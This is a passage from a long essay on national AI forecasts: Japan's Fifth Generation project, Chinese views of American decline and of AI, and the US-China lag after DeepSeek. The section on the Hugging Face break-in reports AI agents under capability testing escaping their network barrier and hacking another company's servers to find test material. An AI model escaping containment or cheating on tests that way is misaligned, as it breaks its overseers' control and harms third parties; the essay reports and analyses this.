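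They visited ICOT in August 1982 and found 40 researchers at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They admitted that most American graduate students would look down on this equipment. They were much more impressed by Fuchi, who had told his hardware team to build a prototype in 18 months when the team thought even two years was reckless.

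Feigenbaum and McCorduck also heard that some of the companies supposedly backing the plan expected it to embarrass Japan and had sent researchers only under pressure from MITI. This was evidence against their theory, in which the state and its firms acted together, but they treated it as a morale problem among a minority at the institute.

A published plan is reasonable evidence of what a government wants and how much it means to spend, but much weaker evidence that anyone can build what the plan describes. Suppose an observer gives Japan a 20% chance of building reasoning computers within ten years. If a country able to build them would publish such a plan 90% of the time, and a country unable to build them would publish it 60% of the time, the plan should raise that chance only to 27%. A working prototype would raise it from 20% to 71% if an able country had a 50% chance of producing one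 and an unable country had a 5% chance. China's published AI targets call for the same caution today as Japan's plan did.

In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven called drawing up the plan the most valuable part of the project, because Japan had gathered the best information from around the world, built a consensus on it and distributed the result to industry. That supports part of Feigenbaum's theory, since MITI was good at getting people to agree on a direction, though agreement helps only if the direction is right.

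### Contemporary doubts

John McCarthy, a Stanford colleague of Feigenbaum's who had named the field of artificial intelligence, made one of the best forecasts in a review of the book for the magazine *Reason* (McCarthy, 1983). He thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted that ICOT could make intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers within ten years, because some of the project's goals required discoveries that nobody could schedule.

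McCarthy worked on giving programs common sense. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on that problem and was told that no one was. His forecast therefore drew on what he had learned there as well as on his view of how science works.

He also thought a single government plan imposed on industry had "great potential for disaster", and recalled that modern integrated circuits used an approach the government had refused to support in 1960. But he still wanted public money for proposals that researchers thought up themselves.

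Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI scientist who had become a critic of his field, pointed out in a review summarised by Garvey that forecasts like those for the Fifth Generation had been made before. In 1958, leading American researchers had claimed that machines with almost the same abilities were close at hand. That history alone gave readers good reason to doubt a ten-year timetable, whichever country had set it.

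### The Western programmes

Governments and companies responded despite these doubts. Thirteen American corporations formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Inman, a retired admiral. They had started organising it in 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book appeared, so the Tokyo announcement had already alarmed them. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, whose goals included tanks that could navigate on their own. British academics, officials and business people attended the 1981 conference, and Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, but Britain set up its own Alvey Programme instead.

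| Programme | Who ran it | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | MITI, through ICOT | About $450 million promised by the government |
| MCC, from 1982 | 13 American companies | The members' own money |
| Strategic Computing, from 1983 | DARPA | About $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey, 1984–90 | British government | About $500 million |
| ESPRIT, from 1984 | European Community | About $1.5 billion over five years |

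The three government programmes in the West came to about $3 billion, over six times what the Japanese government had promised. Garvey describes an arms race in which DARPA's budget encouraged the Europeans to spend more. Each year, Japan's project cost less than 1% of what the Japanese electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research. McCarthy had pointed out in 1983 that the project was a tiny part of the country's computer effort.

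It is hard to tell how many officials believed the forecast and how many only found it useful. Feigenbaum said in 2007 that his book had won over congressional staff and "definitely helped sell that project", meaning Strategic Computing. He had reason to exaggerate his influence, and DARPA wanted to fund work on chips and AI for its own reasons. smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24* quotes a June 1992 *New York Times* article reporting that American computer scientists had overstated the Japanese threat to get more money from their government.

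### What ICOT had built by 1992

The Los Angeles Times (October 1989) reported that the Japanese had a machine with 64 parallel processors, after first promising 1,000. An American scientist at the Argonne laboratory nevertheless credited the Japanese with pioneering some aspects of the technology, and his colleague said they were "completely open" with their results. If Japan had been trying to seize control of the computer industry, it would have had little reason to publish all its results.

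By 1992, ICOT had designed a parallel logic programming language called KL1, written a new operating system in it, and produced five prototype parallel machines. Its researchers had also written a database system, a theorem prover and a program that reasoned about legal cases. ICOT had not built the computer MITI described in 1981, which was meant to learn and hold a conversation. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

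Ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast enough to make ICOT's special hardware hard to justify. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had themselves written that information technology doubled in power every two years on average. At that rate, a special machine that starts out ten times faster than an ordinary one loses its advantage in less than seven years unless engineers redesign it. Companies such as Sun and Intel could pay for constant redesign by selling to many thousands or even millions of customers, but ICOT had almost none. American companies that built special AI computers made the same mistake and ran into the same trouble.

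When several rules might answer a question, a pure logic program can try one and go back to the others if it fails. ICOT's parallel languages committed to one rule and discarded the rest, which made it easier to coordinate many processors. But a program could then miss an answer that its own rules implied, so the languages lost part of the advantage of using logic.

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces part of the same *New York Times* article that reported the exaggeration of the Japanese threat. The article described the project as "fizzling to a close". It reported that MITI's approach had seemed wise in 1982, but that the computer industry had since gone another way and Japan's willingness to stick with a long-term plan had become a liability. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

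### Whose goals it missed

Foreign scientists who came to Tokyo in June 1992 to evaluate the project were much kinder. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for its large gains from parallelism. Shapiro (1992) reread his 1982 report on the project, which listed two main aims, to build integrated systems for the computing of the 1990s and to raise Japan's prestige by doing original research and sharing it. He judged that ICOT had fully achieved both.

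These evaluators were not neutral. While visiting ICOT in 1982, Shapiro had invented a programming language that changed the direction of the project's software. He described the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" lobbied two MITI officials to keep the institute open. MITI's own committee also reported major contributions, but economists who later studied the project thought the committee had been eager to justify the spending.

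Shapiro's criticisms are more credible because they went against his interests. He had hoped that ten years of work would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt, and he conceded that it had not. He thought the people who needed ICOT's applications should have written them, instead of ICOT writing them in an artificial setting. He reported that some speakers called the investment in hardware a mistake, and that everyone seemed to agree the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's machines. ICOT later moved the software to ordinary computers.

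In a later article for *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey argues that the project had never planned any commercial technology. American experts portrayed it as an economic threat, and people later remembered it as a failure, although ICOT had not set out to take over the world's computer industry. Garvey considers the project the first large national AI programme free from military influence and corporate profit motives.

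He is right about products and domination, but the planners did promise more than research. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote them claiming that the new computers would raise productivity in "all industrial fields" and give Japan bargaining power. The planners also described machines that could translate and understand speech, and ICOT did not deliver those. Fuchi told *The New York Times* that critics had once called the project reckless and now blamed it for failing to reach "such grand goals". He was objecting to the change in the criticism, and did not deny that the goals were grand. ICOT therefore did well as a research programme but fell far short of its government's publicity.

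### How the alarm ended

The bad news about ICOT came gradually, over years when few people in Washington had reason to consider it as a whole. No single event refuted the forecast the way the air samples of 1949 had refuted the CIA's date for a Soviet bomb. By June 1992, *The New York Times* reported, most American computer scientists and executives had long since stopped paying attention to the project. The American programmes already had their funding, so nobody needed to defend or withdraw the forecast.

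Feigenbaum conceded that the technology had failed to spread, telling the newspaper that "no one is using the technology," but he still believed that Japan had an advantage. He also led the American government's review of Japanese expert systems, for which a panel visited 19 sites in March 1992. The panel's report, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993), came out in May 1993. When he presented its findings in February 1994, the Stanford University News Service reported, he praised Japanese companies for adopting expert systems without "endless analysis and discussion". One firm, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. His admiration had shifted from the Japanese state's planning to the habits of Japanese companies. He may well have been right, since the panel had seen those companies at work, but his opinion of Japan was already well known when the government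 chose him to lead the review.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had urged Americans to act at once, and Americans had acted, so Feigenbaum could have defended the forecast by saying that his warning kept America ahead. That defence is weak because ICOT's machines lost to ordinary workstations and microprocessors, which companies would have kept improving for their own customers whatever Japan did.

The episode was still a poor test of whether a coordinating state outperforms dispersed firms. Nobody in Japan or elsewhere had built the forecast reasoning machines by the mid-1990s, so neither system won. The American system was also less dispersed than Feigenbaum and McCorduck suggested. McCarthy noted that the federal government had until recently provided virtually all the money for basic computing research. *The New York Times* took the outcome as a reminder that even MITI could misjudge the future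 of technology. Americans were then arguing over whether government should help companies compete, and opponents of such help were bound to welcome the example.

The collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1990 did more to end American fear of Japan than anything ICOT did. The belief that state planning gives a country an advantage in AI outlasted that fear, and Americans now apply it to China. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the contest over the Fifth Generation the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economic power, and looks to it for lessons about the present one. The similarity between the two contests does not prove that the same people applied the belief first to Japan and then to China. China's programme is also far larger, so the failure of Japan's is weak evidence about how China's will end.

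## Beijing's expectation of American decline and its view of AI, 2008–2026

Chinese officials and scholars have long held that the United States is in decline. Like the Soviet forecast of a capitalist crisis, this view goes back to Lenin. He ended *Imperialism* by comparing capitalism to a shell that might decay for a fairly long time but would "inevitably be removed", a line Czin and Matthias quote to explain the Chinese view. But Lenin set no date, so his theory alone cannot explain why Chinese writers began discussing American decline when they did.

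### How the phrase spread

Most Chinese writers who believe in American decline date it from the financial crisis of 2008, according to Michael Swaine's 2021 study for China Leadership Monitor. They later also cited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, political deadlock in Washington and the American handling of COVID-19. Senior officials were more cautious. For several years after the crisis, they talked of mutual respect and cooperation, and some insisted that China's rise did not mean America's decline.

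The phrase "the East is rising and the West is declining" first appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, in 2012. Until about 2016 writers mostly used it to describe developing economies growing faster than rich ones, which was true and easy to check. Around the time of Donald Trump's first election, scholars began applying it to the balance of power among states. In December 2017 Xi Jinping told a conference of Chinese ambassadors that the world was going through "great changes unseen in a century". Many Chinese writers think these changes include the rise of the East. Xi's phrase also covers climate change, new technology and much else, so he could use it often without claiming that America was failing.

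Swaine, and later Czin and Matthias, searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese journals and newspapers, for both phrases.

| Period | "The East is rising and the West is declining" | "Great changes unseen in a century" |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Occasional, mostly about economic growth | Rare |
| 2017–2021 | Spreads as a claim about national power | Shoots up after Xi's speech |
| 2022–2024 | Falls markedly in journals | Falls markedly in journals |
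| 2025 to early 2026 | Rises sharply in newspapers | Rises sharply in newspapers |

Even as their use of this language fell, journals used it much more than they had before Trump's first election. Czin and Matthias don't attribute the fall to any one cause. By 2023 events had gone against the forecast. The American economy was growing strongly, Washington had cut off sales of advanced chips to China, and an American company had released ChatGPT. China had abruptly dropped its "zero COVID" policy, which state media had presented as proof that the Chinese system was better. Scholars may have found the phrase harder to defend or grown tired of it, or officials may have discouraged it because it alarmed foreigners. Counts of the phrase can't distinguish between these explanations.

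In a 2023 speech to new members of the Central Committee, Xi himself still pointed to the "stark contrast" between a rising East and a declining West. Swaine had looked for a public quotation like this in 2021 and not found one, but *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, did not print the speech until January 2025. An analyst who took the falling counts in 2023 as a sign that the leadership was losing confidence would have been misled. As with the leaked speech of 2013, though, Xi was rallying officials and may not have been giving his own estimate.

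Czin and Matthias attribute the revival in 2025 to growing Chinese confidence and to Trump's return and erratic decisions. Much of this was ordinary observation. In a poll by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, most respondents said that the United States was losing relative power, and nearly two-thirds thought that China already matched or exceeded its power and influence. People can therefore believe in American decline without relying on Leninist theory. The official version is doctrinal because of how its defenders treat evidence against it.

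### A diagnosis for every symptom

Czin and Matthias compare Beijing to a doctor who gives the same diagnosis whatever the symptoms. When the Biden administration built up alliances against China, Chinese commentators attributed this to "hegemonic anxiety", the panic of a power losing its grip. When the second Trump administration neglected the same alliances, the state news agency Xinhua called that a sign of decline too. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Trump's tariffs of April 2025 showed that America had lost its confidence. After the United States struck Iran and seized Venezuela's president, some Americans hoped Beijing would notice how strong America still was. Official Chinese media wrote instead about America's collapsing reputation and a return to an age of plunder.

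Lenin taught that threatened capitalists become more violent, so his followers can read American pressure as a sign of weakness. They may be right in a given case, since a declining power could act assertively or pull back, but the two responses cannot both be evidence of decline. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that America is declining, and thinks a declining America would act assertively 70% of the time and a healthy one 50% of the time. If Washington acts assertively, the analyst's confidence should rise to about 85%. If Washington pulls back, it should fall to about 71%. An analyst who would grow more confident in both cases has made a mistake in arithmetic, whether or not America is declining.

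The American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in their "Peak China" theory that China was already in decline, that its leaders knew it, and that they would therefore lash out. Czin and Matthias point out that Chinese analysts say nearly the same about Washington.

Some Chinese officials and scholars have disputed or qualified the forecast of American decline. In July 2021 Le Yucheng, then a vice foreign minister, said that the United States was still the strongest country and would be "insurmountable for a long time to come". Wang Jisi of Peking University, a leading Chinese specialist on America, has summed up his view as "U.S. decline continues, resilience remains." One of the scholars Swaine quotes accepted that the East was rising but expected the West to remain stronger for a long time. Another compared the theory of Western decline with the Western theory that China was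 about to collapse, and thought both too simple. A former vice dean of China Foreign Affairs University argued that American decline would probably not benefit China, which needs stability.

Analysts of this kind can say that evidence of Americans repairing their political system would change their minds. Soviet theorists of the general crisis of capitalism offered less than that, but these analysts give no date for the repair and no way to measure it.

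Swaine doubted in 2021 that Beijing based its policy on a firm belief in irreversible American decline. Others expected such a belief to make China bolder. For the next four years, China mostly complained about American pressure and retaliated little, except for its military response to the House Speaker's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Beijing seems to have reasoned that a declining but still dangerous power is best left alone. The foreign ministry said in 2024 that China would not "gamble" on the United States losing. Czin, who worked on China at the White House from 2021 to 2023, partly credits the Biden administration's diplomacy for China's restraint. His job gave him direct knowledge of that diplomacy but also a possible reason to praise it.

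In the autumn of 2025, shortly before Xi met Trump, China imposed sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. Beijing's belief in American decline had hardly changed since 2021, so it cannot by itself explain why China held back for four years and then escalated. Czin and Matthias think China had spent those years building economic weapons and had become more confident in using them.

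### AI as a tool of production

In Marxist theory, societies change as their tools improve. The scholar Yang Jianlei applied this idea to AI in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What Do We Need More of as AI Grows Stronger?", 2026), a set of essays in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister magazine of *Qiushi*. Yang called AI a new "production tool" that contains past human labour and extends human intelligence. He argued that it was not a form of digital life, because it has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. He thought that both panic about machines replacing humanity and the belief that algorithms could solve everything might lead the country into strategic misjudgement.

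Official policy follows the logic that if AI is a tool, a country gains most by using it everywhere. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Yang thought China was well placed to spread AI widely because it had abundant electricity, every kind of industry, millions of manufacturers willing to try new systems, a great deal of data, and a state able to concentrate resources.

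He was franker about China's weaknesses than Soviet economists could have been in print about their own system in 1948. China still depended on foreigners for the best training chips and the main software used to build models. Worse, in his view, Chinese researchers had got used to "follower-style innovation". They were good at improving methods that others had pioneered, but most of the core theories and breakthroughs behind large models had come from the West.

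Yang then argued that the contest was shifting from the size of models to their practical use, where he thought China was strong. He may be right, but this changes what counts as winning. Someone who expects China to win on practical use can watch American models stay ahead for years without revising their forecast. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued from past industrial revolutions that the country that spreads a general technology most widely tends to come out ahead, as Yang assumes. But Ding judges that China has been worse than the United States at spreading new technology.

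Zhou Tianyong, a former senior official at the Central Party School, raises a different objection in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*. He argues that AI and digital platforms cut costs by replacing workers, equipment and premises, and that each cost saved was somebody's income. Unless the new earnings exceed the lost wages and rents, output per worker can rise while the economy shrinks. Zhou recommends freeing land, labour and capital from government restrictions instead. His argument resembles Lenin's account of firms that produce more than their workers can buy, but his concern is China's economy.

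### From ChatGPT to Claude Mythos

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was hard to reconcile with American decline. Chinese officials did not deny that ChatGPT was impressive. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared AI to football, in which every player dribbles and shoots but few do it as well as Lionel Messi. The next month the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to guard against its risks. The leaders had changed AI policy within months of Xi's speech about a declining West, but they treated ChatGPT as a gap in one technology and kept their larger forecast of American decline.

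In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Xi invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with entrepreneurs in February. In March, Wang Yi generalized from such successes, saying that wherever there is a blockade there will be a breakthrough. Yang repeated the idea the following year, arguing that outside pressure would free China from the Western habit of simply adding more chips and electricity.

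This explanation uses American export controls as a reason to expect Chinese success, although they are evidence that China depends on American technology. The explanation may be partly true, since scarce chips did push DeepSeek to use them efficiently. But Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, only the ban on high-end chips. If officials thought the controls helped China on balance, they would have had less reason to keep asking Washington to lift them. DeepSeek showed that Chinese engineers could work near the frontier, but it was weak evidence for the Party's system of state planning because a private hedge fund had paid for it.

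The American models of 2026 were a harder test. In April Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and said it would not release the model broadly for fear of misuse. A commentary on China-US Focus, a website run from Hong Kong, noted that others had called Mythos a "watershed moment" for cybersecurity and argued that China could play a constructive part in the world's response. Americans had been able to download and test DeepSeek's model, but most Chinese analysts had only Anthropic's account of Mythos and other people's reports, so a sceptic could attribute some of the alarm to marketing.

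By autumn 2026 Chinese writers were drawing nearly opposite conclusions about America's position. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and gathered the main technology companies to sign a safety agreement the same day. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, thought the government was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Jiang Yuhao, writing in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect*, thought the new name was hiding old weaknesses. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang argued that enormous American spending had raised productivity among software developers and data centre operators but hardly at all outside the technology industry.

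Jiang's point about productivity may hold for now, but it is weak evidence of failure, because factories took decades to get much out of electric motors. He also argued that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive work that people can write down as rules. But that July, a writer on *Qiushi*'s own website had described AI agents that broke into another company's servers. He thought they had combined hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route that their designers never imagined.

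### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Foreign analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI or mainly want useful AI throughout the economy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members told Reuters that China was already racing towards AGI.

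People who think China's government is pursuing AGI can cite several pieces of evidence. The Politburo used the words "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, and a month later the Beijing city government published measures to promote it. The city also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In March 2023 the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, proposed that China give AGI the same priority it had once given to its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

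The Chinese term translated as "artificial general intelligence", *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and officials often use it for chatbots and other large models that can do many tasks. Beijing's 2023 measures mostly cover computing power, data and applications for such models. Zhu's proposal shows what a leading scientist wanted, and scientists who ask for a national programme usually stand to run part of it, as Edward Feigenbaum did.

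Those who doubt that Beijing is pursuing AGI cite the AI Plus plan, which sets targets for AI use, and Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 that AI work should be oriented towards applications. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* attributes the difference between Chinese and American aims to history. It argues that the Party values science because it helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and helps the state keep control of a vast country. On this view, the American idea of a "race" obscures what Chinese leaders want from AI.

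Some texts are consistent with either a leadership bent on AGI or one that wants better factories. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, a *Qiushi* article on the AI frontier and the competition over it, Yu (2026) noted that Xi had twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI and considered faster development a strategic question.

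A secret programme is also possible, and public plans would not mention it. But the lack of evidence for such a programme is not evidence that it exists, just as it was not for Team B's undetected Soviet submarine sensors. The allocation of China's scarce advanced chips would be better evidence. If the state reserved most of them for a few very large training runs, that would suggest that leaders cared more about the frontier than their public plans indicate.

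The companies' aims are clearer. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next ones better, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Rivals who want to forecast the lag need to watch these companies even if the doubters are right about the Party.

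Superintelligence is also discussed publicly in China. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence, between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July, Zeng said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

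### The break-in at Hugging Face

About a week later, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the breach, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), by Zhong Yan (2026). Czin and Matthias think that "Zhong Yan" is probably a pseudonym meaning "the Party's voice". In January *Qiushi* had published an article under the same name arguing that the thin savings of American families exposed the failure of the American system.

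Zhong's account of the incident was accurate and clear. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety limits to measure their full ability, but denied them direct internet access. The models found a flaw in the barrier, got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

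Zhong took the danger seriously. He explained that a system without malice can do harm if it pursues a single goal hard enough with enough tools, and that checking each thing it says does not make its overall behaviour safe. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and puts the chance of AI getting completely out of control at 10% to 20%. He also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. This was fairer than Chinese coverage of American decline, in which state media mostly quote Westerners who agree that America is declining. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk.

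He then blamed America's approach to AI. He wrote that Europe regulated so strictly that it held back innovation, while America let the market lead, paid little attention to safety, and so was very likely to see AI go off the rails. He cited the break-in as his example. This conclusion was convenient because it turned a reason to worry about advanced AI everywhere into an argument for Chinese governance. He insisted that stopping AI development was not the right response.

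Market pressure may well have contributed, for instance if OpenAI hurried the test. But a state laboratory testing how well its models could attack computers would also have to relax their limits, and its barrier could also leak. Zhong did not compare OpenAI with laboratories under a different system, and the comparison would be hard to make. Suppose Chinese laboratories were as likely as American ones to have a break-in like this in a given year, say 50%, and would disclose it one time in ten. The chance of hearing about no Chinese break-in would then be 95%. If Chinese governance cut the risk to 10%, that chance would rise only to 99%. The absence of reported Chinese break-ins is therefore almost no evidence that China's system is safer.

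Zhong's claim would count as an explanation rather than an excuse if he expected fewer such incidents in China and would accept reports that could show otherwise. Chinese companies would have to disclose their accidents for such reports to be possible.

### Reading calls to slow down as containment

In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slowing the development of the most capable models. Chinese readers had just learned from a *Global Times* report that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI beyond human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

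Fu Xiaoqiang is president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute attached to the Ministry of State Security. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported in November that Fu had accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals by decoupling their economies, breaking supply chains and applying their laws abroad. He was not writing about proposals to slow AI, but a Chinese official who believed in American decline could easily see such a proposal as another attempt at containment, because American companies would stay ahead if everyone stopped where they were.

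This suspicion had some basis. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the executives calling for restraint, had argued in January 2025 for stricter controls on chip sales to China so that America would keep its lead. But Trump opposed slowing down on the grounds that America must not lose its lead over China, which makes it less likely that the proposed slowdown was an American plan to hold China back. A believer in the containment theory could still answer that the companies were pursuing it without him.

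Officials who distrusted American motives could also fear AI for their own reasons. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, reportedly warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact*, 2026). Nine months earlier, he had written in *Qiushi* that America faced economic decline, social fragmentation and "hegemonic decay". Fu also worried about deepfakes, manipulation of the public mood and attacks that spread through linked financial systems. He wrote that institutions were lagging behind technology, and wanted faster legislation and a national network that would use AI to detect threats. These fears are about losing control of society, which is a separate danger from losing control of the AI itself, and a government could prepare hard for one while ignoring the other.

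### The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article on this second danger. According to jacquesthibs's summary, it contained a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such an explosion in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one.

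The warning went further than earlier writing in the Party's theoretical press. Yang had argued in June, in *Qiushi*'s sister magazine, that AI was a tool without judgement or will. Zhong had accepted in July that a machine could pursue a goal dangerously, but the goal was one people had set, under a system he considered careless. A machine that acquires goals nobody intended does not fit the definition of a tool very well, and if a Chinese model could go through the same process, the danger does not depend on capitalism. The three texts came from different writers with different standing, so they do not prove that any one person in the leadership had changed his mind.

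The article did not call for slowing AI down. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may think it expressed only the journal's own view and reflected no change in policy.

Some Chinese readers thought that by *zhineng baofa* the article's writer meant a burst of rapid progress, and was not necessarily endorsing Good's argument about machines designing better machines. *Baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption, an epidemic or a sudden burst of activity, whereas the usual Chinese translation of Good's idea uses *baozha*, the ordinary word for a bomb going off. But the passage about human survival is alarming on either reading.

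The article's timing weakens it as evidence that China's leaders seriously feared losing control of AI. It came out a few days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, after which Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 20% chance that the leaders had this fear. If leaders who had it would allow such an article at such a time 30% of the time, and leaders who only wanted a smooth summit would allow it 15% of the time, the observer should still raise the estimate to about 33%. The increase would have been larger if the article had appeared in a month without a summit, or if officials had followed it with rules that burdened Chinese companies.

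In September the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American switch from AI to "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Xi maintained that the technology must develop under human control.

In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and that fears were no reason to restrict it. But according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, sia.ru's Russian report of the speech, he would allow limits on systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals, which is close to the danger described in *Qiushi*. His rule would work only if somebody noticed the change in time, and OpenAI had identified its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face only after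 they had got in.

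## Washington's belief in a lasting lead over China, 2022–2026

American officials' belief that China would stay years behind in AI was recent. In March 2021 a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security warned that China could overtake the United States in the field within ten years. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States had effectively lost the contest. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for months no Chinese company had a comparable product.

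### The forecast before 2025

Many Americans believed that Chinese engineers copied rather than invented. In 2014, Vice President Joe Biden challenged Air Force cadets to name one innovative product from China. Frontier models also seemed to need thousands of the most advanced chips, and the best came from the American company Nvidia. If both beliefs were right, Washington could keep China behind by blocking the sale of those chips to it.

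In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed the first export controls. They covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, since companies train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that exchanged data with other chips much more slowly, and sold it legally to China until the department banned it in October 2023.

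Forecasters made similar estimates of China's lag. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. Raimondo said "a couple of years" that December, and Schmidt gave about the same figure. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, also put the gap at about two years. Tsai had no stake in American superiority, so the estimate did not come only from ideology. The ideological belief was that the lag would last because of the kind of country China was.

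Some people gave up this forecast before DeepSeek became famous. Schmidt had already changed his mind, and in December 2024 Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She now thought American spending on innovation mattered more than the controls she had enforced.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built from V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, but hid the steps and kept its method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights, let users read its reasoning and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek reported that R1 correctly answered 79.8% of problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1.

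DeepSeek's engineers first gave V3 problems with answers that a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and automatically rewarded it for correct answers. This experimental model had no human examples of reasoning to imitate, but it learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its mistakes. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for R1 the engineers began with a small set of readable worked examples and then applied the same kind of reward.

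The figure that made R1 famous, about $6 million, was an estimate of the cost of the final training run of V3, the model from which R1 was made. In its report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied the run's 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.58 million. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. The run used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, and at roughly $30,000 each those chips would have cost about $60 million to buy. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to an article DeepSeek's researchers published in *Nature* in September 2025.

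*China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation concerned about AI risk, compares the $6 million for DeepSeek's training run with the "tens of millions" that American companies were spending to train a model. That comparison is fair, and DeepSeek was cheaper. Many headlines instead compared the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on whole data centres.

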